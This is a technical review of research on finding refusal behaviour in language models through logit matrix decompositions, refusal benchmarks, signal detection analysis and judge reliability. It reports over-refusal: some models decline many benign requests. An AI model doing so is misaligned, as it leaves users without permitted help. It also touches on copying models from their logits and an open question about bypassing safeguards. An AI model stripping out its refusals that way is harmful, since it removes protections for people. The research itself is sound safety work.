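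The low-rank structure appears early in training. Golowich and colleagues compared saved versions of OLMo-1b, from the untrained model to the final one, on the same set of about 4,000 histories and futures. The average KL divergence at a given rank dropped sharply near the start of training, then rose slowly towards its final value. They do not establish the cause. One possibility is that a model early in training predicts mostly from the last few words. Because every history is followed by the same futures, the rows would then be nearly identical and the table close to rank one. As the model learned to use more of the history, the rows would diverge and the table would need more components.

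### Relationships between prompts

In a low-rank table, many rows are approximately weighted sums of others. To find out what these relationships represent, Golowich and colleagues first looked for the row closest to each history's row. They print the first ten pairs in the set, most of which share a topic or a type of text. A fragment about Shiroro Airfield in Nigeria was closest to one about a Canadian air base that became a municipal airport. Other pairs matched text about a German submarine with text about a German floatplane, and a clergyman's career in Australia with a woman's positions at a Christian association in New Zealand. A few pairs have little in common, such as a fragment on airline deregulation and one on Green parties.

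They then tested whether the relationships depend on the choice of futures. They shuffled tokens across all the futures to produce nonsense, and built a second table from the nonsense futures and the same 10,000 histories. For each table they took the subspace spanned by the strongest row patterns, then measured the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. A cosine of 1 means the subspaces share a direction, and 0 means a direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. At ranks from 10 to 322, a large fraction of the cosines were close to 1. For two random subspaces of dimension 322, the average squared cosine would be about 0.03.

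The subspaces also overlapped substantially between every pair of trained models, including Mamba and the transformers. They overlapped much less when one model was untrained, though still slightly more than random subspaces would. Golowich and colleagues suggest that even a transformer with random weights gives similar predictions for very similar texts.

They conclude that the relationships are, at least to some extent, properties of the texts themselves. This makes the shared patterns less promising as a guide to refusal. Developers train their models to refuse different things, so a pattern that appears in models from several developers is more likely to reflect topic or style than refusal. Nonsense futures also contain no coherent replies, so a pattern that remains after the shuffling may have nothing to do with how a model answers a request.

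Overlapping subspaces can also have different individual components. Because of rotation ambiguity, two tables can share all 322 dimensions while every component in one is a blend of many in the other. Directions found in one model but not another may be a better place to look for differences in refusal, but Golowich and colleagues do not interpret them.

### Generating text from other prompts' logits

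If a prompt's row is a weighted sum of other rows, the same weights should predict how the model continues that prompt. Golowich and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called LinGen and tested it on OLMo-1b.

They start with a target prompt, 40,000 other histories and 10,000 futures, all from Wikipedia. They cut these from 30-token passages, so that histories are 8 to 30 tokens long and futures are the remainder of a passage. They compute the target's row and the rows of the other histories, again with 50 tokens per future. They then use linear regression to weight the other histories so that the weighted sum of their rows is as close as possible to the target's row. These weights stay fixed.

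To generate the first token, the program runs the model on every history and records the next-token logits. It multiplies each set of logits by the history's weight, adds the results, converts the sum to probabilities with the softmax function and samples a token. It then appends this token to every history and repeats the process to generate the next one. At this stage, the target prompt affects the text only through the weights.

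For example, two histories might assign logits to three possible tokens, "is", "was" and "has". The first history gives 3, −1 and −2, and the second gives 1, 1 and −2. With weights of 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 5, −3 and −2. Softmax converts this to a 99.9% probability of "is", compared with 97.6% and 48.8% for the two histories alone. Negative weights can produce distributions outside the range of the original ones, so the target's behaviour need not be a blend of the other histories' behaviours.

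Golowich and colleagues generated five continuations of 15 tokens for each of 50 target prompts. For each continuation, they summed the KL divergence between the procedure's distribution and the model's distribution after the target prompt over the 15 tokens. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens across all the histories, and likewise across the futures, before fitting the weights. The table compares the averages with three baselines.

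| Method | Ordinary histories | Shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen with weights fitted to the first token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| Earlier version of OLMo-1b | 6.46 | 6.55 |

Even with nonsense histories, the procedure's output was closer to the final model's output than an earlier checkpoint's was. That checkpoint was saved at the end of the first stage of training, after about 4 trillion tokens. The second row shows that including futures helps. Weights fitted only to the first token predict that token well, but their errors grow quickly on later tokens.

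A total of 4.95 is still a noticeable difference, because it means that a typical continuation is about 140 times as likely under the procedure as under the model, or about 1.4 times per token. Golowich and colleagues' samples with nonsense histories are often recognisably related to the target without continuing it naturally. For example, a fragment about an Indian man who "has been twice" something continues with "the National Head of Dairy Labelling 2004 and 2014".

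The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, because fitting the weights requires the target's own logits after all 10,000 futures, so the model has already processed the target prompt many times before generation starts. Later tokens also depend less on the target and more on the text generated so far, which the program appends to every history. Golowich and colleagues say this is probably why the errors generally shrink at later tokens. They also prove an upper bound on the KL divergence that grows with the length of the continuation and the size of the weights, but say it is too loose to apply directly to real models. They leave open whether the low-rank structure could be used to bypass a model's safeguards, and whether it suggests ways to protect them.

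The measurements also don't show whether the procedure preserves different response modes. The KL divergence averages over the text that the procedure generates, so it gives little weight to responses that the procedure leaves out. If a model refused a prompt half the time, and the procedure never refused but otherwise reproduced the model perfectly, the total KL divergence would be only log 2, or about 0.69. With a 5% refusal rate, the total would be 0.05. Totals of 2.85 and 4.95 are large enough that the procedure could have lost an entire response mode.

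### Input-switched affine networks

Golowich and colleagues prove that a model with an exactly low logit rank is equivalent to an input-switched affine network, a much simpler kind of model that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. This network keeps all its information about the text so far in a hidden state of d numbers. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get the next token's logits and samples a token from them. It then multiplies the state by another matrix, chosen according to the sampled token, to get the new state. The version in the theorem can also use different matrices at each position.

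By the theorem, a model can be written as such a network with d numbers in its state if and only if its extended logit matrices, each built from histories of a single length, have rank at most d. One direction follows from how the network works. After a given history, the network has a state x. Each future token multiplies x by a fixed matrix, and a final matrix turns the result into logits. All the logits in that history's row are therefore linear functions of the same d numbers, so the matrix has rank at most d.

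For the other direction, suppose the table has rank d. At each length, every row is a weighted sum of the rows of d basis histories, and the weights for a text serve as its hidden state. Adding a token to a basis history produces a longer history, whose row is a weighted sum of the basis rows at the next length. Those weights form the matrix that updates the state. The proof needs centred logits because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts a constant that is not a linear function of the state.

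A small state can still produce complicated behaviour. Golowich and colleagues give the example of noisy parity, where a model generates a string of random bits followed by a final bit. The final bit usually shows whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even, but it is wrong with a fixed probability. The logit rank is at most two, however long the string is, because the model only has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. Yet a standard assumption in cryptography is that no efficient algorithm can learn the secret positions from samples.

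The same construction, applied to refusals, shows that low rank alone does not make a refusal rule easy to discover. If the random bits represent features of a request and the final bit represents the response, the model refuses 90% of requests with an odd number of the secret features and 10% of the others. Changing a single secret feature reverses the usual response, so this is an extreme between-prompt split. A decomposition could still sort the requests in the table into two groups, as in the earlier two-prompt example, but it would not reveal the rule. Under the cryptographic assumption, nobody could efficiently work out the rule from a sample of requests and responses, though a researcher who could choose the requests would find it easily by changing one feature at a time.

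### Learning a model from its logits

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, which the same three researchers released in December 2025, studies whether an algorithm can learn a model of low logit rank by submitting any text it chooses and receiving the logits for the next token. The earlier study had proved that this is possible when the rank is exactly low, but left open the case where it is only approximately low.

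The new paper defines a model as having ε-approximate logit rank d if tables of rank d differ from its true logits by at most ε on average. The average is over histories and futures drawn separately from the model's own text, except that the last token in each is random. The measurements used 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, each 1 to 20 tokens long, generated with a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The average error fell as the rank increased, with a slope of about −0.1 on a log-log plot. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by only 37%, and halving the error requires about a thousand times the rank.

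The main theorem shows that an algorithm can learn a close copy of such a model in time polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The theorem covers the right kind of structure, but its guarantee requires the error to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. The measured error falls as about 1/d^0.1, which is too slow to meet this condition, as the paper acknowledges.

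The algorithm queries logits because samples leave out information that it needs. Suppose the logits for complying and refusing are 40 and 0 after one prompt, and 40 and 20 after another. The probability of a refusal is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the first case and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second, so no realistic number of samples would distinguish the two. But if a weighted sum multiplies both rows of logits by 1/40, the refusal probabilities become 27% and 38%. An algorithm that combines rows therefore needs to measure such differences, even though they have no visible effect on the original responses. For the same reason, a strong component in a logit table may describe differences between responses that the model practically never gives.

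The algorithm finds the futures it needs iteratively. It starts with an arbitrary set and uses it to build a provisional copy of the model. It then samples new futures and checks whether the copy's logits match the original's. If they don't, it adds a future on which they disagree and repeats the process. Each added future covers a direction that the previous ones did not, so in a space of d dimensions the algorithm adds at most about d futures at each position in the text, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm also recalculates the weights for all positions together, because updating the weights one token at a time could make them grow exponentially.

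The researchers also ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced text such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

A close copy could still lack a rare response mode. The theorem measures the difference between the copy and the original by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same set of texts. If this distance is 0.01, the copy may lack a behaviour that appears in fewer than 1% of the model's texts. Similarly, Golowich and colleagues guarantee only that their earlier algorithm covers the dimensions that are not too rare, because part of a model's rank may come from sequences so rare that the algorithm cannot find them.

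### A direct test on refusals

Neither paper tests whether the components separate refusals from compliant responses. The measurements use fragments of documents, code and web pages, without requests or refusal labels.

Even for a chat model, the average KL divergence can miss rare refusals, just as the total squared error can. Suppose the model refuses a request with 99% probability, but the truncated table gives refusal a probability of only 1%. The KL divergence there is about 4.5, a very large error. But once a reply has begun with "I'm sorry, but", the next tokens are predictable without the request, so the error may affect only a few futures. If it affects one request in a hundred and one future in a hundred, it adds just 0.00045 to the average.

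A direct test would use a chat model and pairs of requests that share a topic and most of their wording, where the model refuses one and answers the other. Researchers would sample many replies to each request and label them to estimate its refusal rate. The continuations would have to include the empty one and openings such as "I", after which the model can still refuse or comply. For each opening, the logit table should keep the tokens that are likely after the full requests, so that it includes the words that begin a refusal.

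The researchers would then decompose the table without using the labels, choose a component using half of the pairs, and test it on the other half. The separate test set is needed because a search through many components will find some that appear to work. With 50 refused and 50 answered requests, the best of 322 unrelated components would typically reach an AUC of about 0.67 by chance. The component should also do better than a classifier given only the wording of the request, and better than the summed probabilities of common refusal openings. If it did no better than that sum, the decomposition would be a needlessly complicated way to measure something that can be read directly from the logits.

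Another check would be to predict each request's refusal rate from the truncated table and record the rank at which the predictions become accurate. If 10 components were enough, refusal would be among the strongest patterns in the model's output. If thousands were needed, the table could still be approximately low-rank in the sense of both papers, but its leading components would be of little use for finding refusals.

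Requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers need additional rows, in which each request is followed by different openings sampled from the model's replies. The researchers could then check whether a component separates the openings that lead to refusals from those that lead to answers, within the same request. The component would have to do this for requests that were not used to choose it, and for openings that do not already contain an apology or an agreement to help.

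## Labelled responses across prompts and models

To check whether a component separates refusals from answers, researchers need to know which replies are refusals. Several studies from 2026 provide such labels. They give the same prompts to several models and use other models as judges to assign each reply to one of a few defined response modes. This produces a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each model, and a response mode in each cell. If the table includes an open model, researchers could compute its logits on the same prompts and compare their components with the labels, which the work on logit matrices has not done. Errors in the labels would make this comparison less reliable.

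### Response modes drawn from observed replies

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared six models from different developers: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B. The main test has 300 items, each consisting of a base prompt and a steered version that adds pressure. There are three groups of 100:

- Values conflict: the base prompt might ask for a message to comfort a friend whose father has just died. The steered version tells the model to be excessively cheerful and playful.
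- Reasoning elicitation: the steered version asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step.
- Reasoning suppression: the steered version tells the model to leave ethics out of its answer, for example when advising someone who missed an important deadline at work.

None of the items asks for dangerous content, so a refusal here usually means rejecting a tone or an instruction.

To define the response modes, Jalal-Kamali used a model to help read the replies to 20 items per group, identified possible recurring patterns, and discarded those that the replies did not support. The definitions then stayed fixed. All six models judged every reply without being told which model wrote it. There were 4,080 replies and 24,480 judgments, including those for 40 further items used to check the method. Each reply's final label was the one chosen most often by the five models that had not written it.

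When asked for its reasoning, GPT-5 withheld it but still answered the question on 99 of 100 items. The other five models never did this in 500 replies. A benchmark that records only whether the model answered would count these 99 replies as compliance. Jalal-Kamali notes that the label for this behaviour came from reading GPT-5's replies, which partly explains why it fits them so well.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 were also the only models that regularly resisted instructions to leave ethics out, and they did so in different ways. The table shows the number of replies out of 100.

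| Model | Complies but objects to the instruction | Rejects the instruction and withholds the content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other three models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals for Claude and GPT-5 are similar, so a single label for resistance would hide most of the difference between them. When Jalal-Kamali repeated the analysis without the items used to write the definitions, Claude and GPT-5 together still resisted in 33 of 160 replies, compared with 1 of 320 for the other four models.

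### A direction for asking questions in Llama

Jalal-Kamali also looked for one of these behaviours in the activations of Llama, the only model in the study with both open weights and a matching public version. Llama asked for clarification on 42 of the 100 base prompts in the values-conflict group, answered the other 58, and refused none. The probe and the intervention therefore concern asking for clarification versus answering, and the direction they identify is not a refusal direction.

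For each prompt, Jalal-Kamali recorded the activations at the last token before the reply and trained a linear probe to predict which response would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on prompts it had not been trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had written none of the replies, reached 0.72. Much of the signal may therefore come from how ambiguous the prompts are, which any competent model could represent.

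For the intervention, Jalal-Kamali used half of the prompts to calculate the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, then added this direction to the activations while Llama replied to the other half. Without the intervention, Llama asked for clarification on 40% of them. The strongest push towards clarification raised this to 86%, and the strongest push away reduced it to zero. These pushes were about as long as a typical activation vector at that layer, but pushes a quarter as strong also changed the rate, to 50% and 16%.

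Removing the direction from every layer reduced clarification requests from 21 to 9 out of 50. When the two halves swapped roles, requests fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 requests in the first test and 23 in the second. The direction therefore contributes to most of the clarification requests, but some remain without it.

The experiments also suggest that whether Llama asks for clarification depends mostly on the prompt. If it had a 42% chance of asking on every prompt, a probe that reads only the prompt could do no better than guessing, and two replies to the same prompt would agree about 51% of the time. When Jalal-Kamali generated new replies to 50 of the prompts, 48 received the same label as the originals. The new replies used greedy decoding, so labels might still change occasionally under ordinary sampling.

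### Components of a table of refusal rates

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) applied PCA directly to labelled refusals. Their benchmark has 542 requests. Models should refuse 398 of these for general users and answer the other 144. They sent each request to 52 models, ten times per model. The matrix has a row for each model and a column for each request, and each entry is the model's average refusal rate on that request. Because the matrix is model-by-request rather than prompt-by-output, its components describe how models differ from one another. The labels also reduce each reply to one of two outcomes before PCA is applied.

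The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and tracks how often a model refuses overall. The second accounts for 10% and tracks which requests it refuses. Anthropic's models are at one end of the second component, in contrast to recent models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To interpret this component, Marshall and colleagues compared each request's weight in it with ratings of the request. The weights had a clear but modest correlation of 0.36 with a scale between practical and conceptual requests, which explains about 13% of the variation in the weights. The correlations with detail, creativity, required skill and length were all 0.11 or smaller in size. They conclude that Anthropic's models more often refuse conceptual requests as well as highly practical ones.

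The second component may reflect the models' strictness rather than a separate tendency. Marshall and colleagues found that strict models tend to refuse nearly everything that more permissive models refuse, and other requests too. If this pattern were perfect and the models' refusal rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a single number, the model's strictness, would determine its whole row. PCA would still find many components, with 61% of the variance in the first and 15% in the second. The second component would place the strictest and most permissive models at one end and the middle ones at the other. Among the requests, it would contrast those that only the strictest models refuse with those that most models refuse.

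This could produce some of the correlation with conceptual requests. The 144 requests that models should answer are generally more conceptual than the other 398, and mainly the strictest models refuse any of them. However, two Grok models refuse a noticeably different set of requests than other models of similar strictness do, so the second component probably reflects more than strictness. Calculating the correlation separately for each set would show whether it depends on the difference between them.

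PCA subtracts averages, so the components also show little about refusals that all the models share, such as their refusals of the ten requests that every model refused in at least seven runs out of ten.

### Willingness to refuse and the ability to tell requests apart

A model with a high refusal rate may be good at recognising harmful requests, or it may be reluctant to answer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the BioTIER requests it should refuse, the highest rate of the 52 models, but it also refused 23.7% of those it should answer. Distinguishing the two explanations requires labelling the requests as well as the replies.

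Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They calculated the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, H, and the share of safe requests that it refuses, F. They then converted both into positions on a standard normal curve, z(H) and z(F), and combined them into two measures:

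- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals distinguish unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model has a stronger tendency to refuse requests of either kind. For example, a model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If a new instruction raises these rates to 93% and 31%, d′ stays at about 2 but c falls to about −0.5. The model refuses more unsafe requests only because its overall tendency to refuse has increased. If the rates had instead changed to 93% and 7%, d′ would have risen to about 3 and c would have stayed at 0.

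Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the user's request the same and changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, such as those that prioritise answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague statement to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases. They tested 13 models and collected 2,420,427 valid responses.

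The table shows each factor's partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation the factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

| Factor | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both d′ and the criterion, while the system prompt mainly affected the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusal (average criterion 0.302) than under prompts that prioritised answering (0.553). For a model with a d′ of 2.36, this difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily, but had no statistically significant effect on d′.

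The refusal analysis used only 850 of the items for the ten open models. The rest, about three quarters, tested how the models handle conflicting instructions. The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had just 28 to 30 requests each. The main pattern remained when Gupta and Tanwisuth limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests, although the estimates of d′ changed.

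The replies were also sorted into six policies: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help, following higher-priority instructions, and treating quoted or retrieved text as information instead of instructions. Each policy became more common when the system prompt asked for it, but none became universal. Clarification rose from 32.3% of replies to 47.4%, refusal from 15.5% to 20.8%, and safe help from 2.8% to 6.8%.

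These results mean that if an unsupervised decomposition finds a component that tracks refusal frequency, the component may reflect only the models' criterion, or how readily they refuse. It could be strong even if all the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well. A model's ability to distinguish them can also change, as it did when Gemini 3.1 Pro improved between two tests several weeks apart. Marshall and colleagues found that its refusals of requests it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate of answering benign requests changed by no more than about two percentage points.

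In the original test, none of Gemini's refusals came as a signal from the developer's interface, but in the retest almost all of them did. If a separate filter produces a refusal, the refusal may not appear in the model's logits, in which case decomposing them would not reveal it.

### Agreement between judges

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In Jalal-Kamali's study, kappa was much lower for the finest distinction. On the steered items about leaving ethics out, it was 0.900 for whether a reply resisted or complied, 0.812 for which of two ways the 47 resisting replies resisted, and 0.406 for which of three ways the complying replies complied. The three kinds of compliance differ in whether ethical considerations are absent, mentioned briefly or presented as strategic advice.

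Agreement was also lower on the base prompts. For the values-conflict group, it was 0.893 on the steered prompts but 0.533 on the base prompts, which supplied the labels for the Llama probe. These values cover all the labels in the group, so agreement on clarification alone may have been higher.

The judges' labels also depend on the information they see. Jalal-Kamali's judges saw the prompt, the reply and a note on what the item was meant to test. In a check on 216 replies, second labels made with the same information matched the originals 96.3% of the time. Without the note, this fell to 86.6%, and the drop was largest for the items about leaving ethics out. The note may have helped the judges understand the item or led them to find the behaviour it described.

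Gupta and Tanwisuth took the opposite approach and showed their judge only the reply. This prevented it from guessing what the system prompt had asked for, but some replies are hard to classify without the request. Labels from three versions of the judge's instructions had an average pairwise kappa of 0.747. All three used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they could produce the same errors.

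A human rater who also saw only the replies agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105. Agreement was high for replies the rater considered compliance (35 of 38), refusal (18 of 21) or clarification (14 of 15), but low for safe help (5 of 27). Of the other 22 replies the rater considered safe help, the judge labelled 15 as compliance, six as refusal and one as clarification. Gupta and Tanwisuth examined the disagreements and found that both the rater and the judge had sometimes misapplied the definitions, so the human labels are not a fully reliable standard either.

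The studies define refusal differently, so they would count different replies as refusals even if all the judges were accurate. The table applies their definitions to three kinds of reply, using Jalal-Kamali's labels for the values-conflict group.

| Reply | Jalal-Kamali | Marshall and colleagues | Gupta and Tanwisuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines but offers a safe alternative | Refusal with an alternative | Refusal | Safe help (not a refusal) |
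| Gives the content with a disclaimer | Compliance with disavowal | Not a refusal | Compliance |
| Asks a question before answering | "Derail" | Refusal, because the requested content is missing | Clarification (not a refusal) |

A model that redirects every harmful request to a safe alternative would therefore have a refusal rate of 100% under one definition and 0% under another. In the signal detection analysis, it would appear unable to distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

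Label errors also limit the measured performance of a correct method. Suppose a component ranks every refused prompt above every answered one, refusals and answers are equally common, and the judge mislabels 10% of replies at random. The component's AUC against these labels would be 0.90 instead of 1. The effect is much larger for rare behaviour. If only 1% of replies are refusals and the judge mislabels 5% of replies at random, most of the replies labelled as refusals are answers, and the same component would have an AUC of about 0.58.

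### Modes and variation that labels miss

A fixed list of labels can miss a response mode that nobody anticipated. Jalal-Kamali looked for signs of this by comparing the 20 items used to write the definitions with the 80 others in each group. Catch-all categories held 10.8% of replies for the items used to write the definitions and 9.1% for the others, and the judges agreed at least as well on the others. A common new mode would probably have increased the catch-all share or the disagreement, but a rare one might not have, especially if it resembled a mode already on the list.

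Labels that record only refusal can also hide large differences among the remaining replies. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to produce misleading arguments, such as personal attacks on an opponent. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 52.8%. But only 0.3% of Claude's replies contained such an argument without a label or disclaimer, compared with 14.4% for GPT-5.5. In most of its other replies, Claude named the misleading technique while using it, which Kanke calls "labeled compliance".

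Finer labels would capture this difference, but they are not always reliable. In Kanke's study, two judges had a kappa of 0.97 for refusals but only 0.45 for "soft refusals", in which substantial disclaimers undercut the argument. The judges agreed on 94.7% of replies when labelling soft refusals, but only about 5% of replies were soft refusals, so two judges assigning the label at random at that rate would agree about 90% of the time. Kanke had no human labels for comparison and points out that agreement between judges does not show that they are correct.

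Replies with the same label can also follow from different reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, whose replies include its reasoning, never resisted Jalal-Kamali's instructions to leave ethics out. Its reasoning mentioned the ethical concern before setting it aside in 83 of the 100 cases, and did not mention it in the other 17. Merely repeating the instruction not to discuss ethics counts as a mention, so the 83 cases do not show that the model had reservations.

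Sampling is a separate problem from the choice of labels. Jalal-Kamali collected one reply from each model for each prompt. This hardly matters for GPT-5, which showed the behaviour in 99 of 100 replies, so the behaviour must be very common on most of the prompts. Claude's 17 objections in 100 replies, however, could come from differences between prompts, variation between replies to the same prompt, or both. Gupta and Tanwisuth set the temperature to zero for the open models whose settings they describe. Their design shows how the response to a request changes with the system prompt, but shows little about how it varies when the system prompt stays the same.

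Marshall and colleagues ran each request ten times, which reveals some of this variation. All 52 models refused the same ten requests in at least seven of the ten runs, but only four of those requests were refused by every model in every run. For each of the other six, at least one model answered between one and three times. Ten runs will still often miss an answer that a model gives only 5% of the time.

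## Decompositions of text statistics and of responses to changed training data

Models learn their responses from text, so researchers can also look for distinct patterns in the text itself. Chen and Murfet did this in April 2025 by decomposing text statistics into data modes. Related studies from the research group Timaeus measured how parts of small models respond when the training text changes slightly.

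### Data modes

Chen and Murfet start with the probability q(y | x) that a continuation y follows a context x in real text. These probabilities form a table with a row for each context and a column for each continuation, like the tables in earlier sections except that it describes text instead of a model. The table defines a linear map from any weighting of contexts to the weighted sum of their rows. For example, putting half the weight on each of two contexts gives the average of their distributions. SVD splits the map into data modes, each of which pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over continuations.

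Before the decomposition, Chen and Murfet multiply each row by the square root of the context's frequency, which gives rare patterns smaller singular values. They define an absolute bigram as a continuation that always follows one context and never occurs anywhere else, and prove that it forms its own data mode, with a singular value equal to the square root of its frequency. An absolute bigram that occurs once in 10,000 contexts has a singular value of 0.01, and one that occurs once in a million has 0.001. The normalisation that Huang and colleagues use would give both a value of 1.

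Several contexts that lead to the same continuation can form a single data mode. If a thousand requests, each making up a millionth of the text, all led to the same refusal sentence and no other context did, they would form one data mode with a singular value of about 0.03. If each request led to a differently worded refusal, they would form a thousand data modes, each with a singular value of 0.001. The number of data modes that correspond to one response mode therefore depends on how much the wording varies.

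To find data modes in real text, Chen and Murfet counted sequences in 15,000 to 25,000 documents from the Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models. They dropped contexts and continuations that occurred fewer than 5, 10 or 20 times, depending on their length, and computed the 100 strongest components of each table. Some examples are:

| Context length | Main continuation | Contexts with high weights | Singular value |
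|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | "," | "Additionally", "Similarly" | 33.89 |
| 2 tokens | "to" | "in response", "in order", "were subjected" | 46.18 |
| 2 tokens | ")" | "(ii", "(v" | 22.45 |
| 3 tokens | ", and the" | ", bright field", "population is 383" | 5.58 |

These singular values are larger than 1 because the counts leave out the frequency weighting. Without this weighting, a set of contexts that always leads to one continuation has a singular value equal to the square root of the number of contexts. The value of 46.18 corresponds to about 2,130 two-token contexts after which the next token is nearly always "to", and 5.58 corresponds to about 31 three-token contexts.

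The examples reflect grammar, punctuation and repeated phrases. Counting works for such short contexts because they recur often, but a whole request rarely appears twice in the same words. A three-token context would keep only the last few words of most requests, which may not include the words that make a request harmful.

### Contexts with two likely continuations

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a sentence has just ended and the text can continue with a capitalised word or a new line. Of three equally common contexts, one is always followed by the capitalised word, one is always followed by the new line, and the third can be followed by either, with probabilities a and 1 − a. The two data modes from the SVD are a weighted average of the two continuations and a contrast between them. The third context has zero weight in the contrast,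 whatever the value of a.

The same calculation applies to three prompts: one that a model always answers, one that it always refuses, and one that it sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. The component that contrasts answers with refusals gives the third prompt zero weight. But a zero weight doesn't identify prompts that get both kinds of response. If the model answers the third prompt 99% of the time, the weight is still zero, although the model treats that prompt almost exactly like the first.

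The result also depends on how common each prompt is. Suppose the model answers the third prompt half the time, and the always-answered prompt is three times as common as each of the others. Before scaling, the contrast is then 0.12 for the answered prompt, −0.99 for the refused one and −0.44 for the third. Subtracting the average row, as PCA does, avoids the problem. With only two outcomes, this leaves a single component that orders the prompts by how often the model answers them.

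### The effective distribution

Chen and Murfet simplify the text distribution by dropping data modes below a chosen cutoff. Because truncation alone can produce negative probabilities, they consider only the valid probability distributions that the remaining modes can form. The effective distribution is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original.

The earlier pair of prompts had compliance rates of 90% and 10%. Dropping the second component leaves only one valid distribution, in which both prompts have a compliance rate of 50%.

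The effective distribution is undefined when the cutoff leaves a row of zeros, a case that Chen and Murfet's definition does not address. For the earlier table with one refusal among 10,000 prompts, any table built from the first component alone gives the refused prompt such a row. The same happens whenever the cutoff removes an absolute bigram.

### The learning coefficient

Chen and Murfet use the effective distribution to explain the local learning coefficient, which describes how much room there is to change a model's weights without raising its loss. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. Near the trained weights, the region where the loss is within ε of the minimum has a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the learning coefficient.

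If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the region where the loss is below ε has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the first region by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. In a standard statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. It can be lower in a neural network, where many changes to the weights make little difference to the output.

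Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This procedure starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch of text, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise. The estimate is nβ times the amount by which the average loss of the sampled weights exceeds the loss of the trained weights, where n is the number of data points and β is a setting called the inverse temperature.

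Chen and Murfet prove that this estimate is nearly the same for the original text and for the effective distribution, provided the model is insensitive to the difference between them. Replacing one distribution with the other must change the gradient of the loss by less than a constant A, and the loss itself by less than a constant B, at all the weights that the sampling might reach. For the settings they use with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and assuming that the gradient's length never exceeds 10, the two estimates differ by at most about

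100·A / (30 − M) + 20·B.

M is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change, and the proof requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers. The closest figure they cite is about 150, for a small image-recognition network. They suggest halving nβ and doubling the pull towards the trained weights, which would raise the limit on M from 30 to 120.

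They do not measure A or B either. They argue that A should be small for weak data modes because models learn coarse distinctions before fine ones and have limited capacity to memorise rare pairs. Their argument for B relies on any particular long sequence being very rare and treats every weak data mode as an absolute bigram. The proof also requires large batches of text, but researchers use small ones in practice.

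A and B can be small for a rare behaviour even if the model has learned it perfectly. Suppose a request makes up one millionth of the text and is always followed by a refusal, and the model refuses it 99% of the time. Replacing the refusals in the text with compliant answers raises the loss on that request by log 99, or about 4.6, but the average loss by only 4.6 millionths. This adds less than 0.0001 to the bound. The request's effect on the gradient is also divided by a million. So a learning coefficient that hardly changes is not evidence that a model lacks a rare behaviour. Chen and Murfet suggest that a higher inverse temperature would make the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns, but say that researchers have not yet studied the temperature's effect well.

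### Susceptibilities

The same kind of sampling can show how individual parts of a model respond to particular changes in the text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace a small share h of the training distribution q with another distribution q′, which gives (1 − h)·q + h·q′. They then calculate how quickly the average of some measurement φ over the sampled weights would change as h rises from zero. This rate, divided by nβ, is the susceptibility:

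χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

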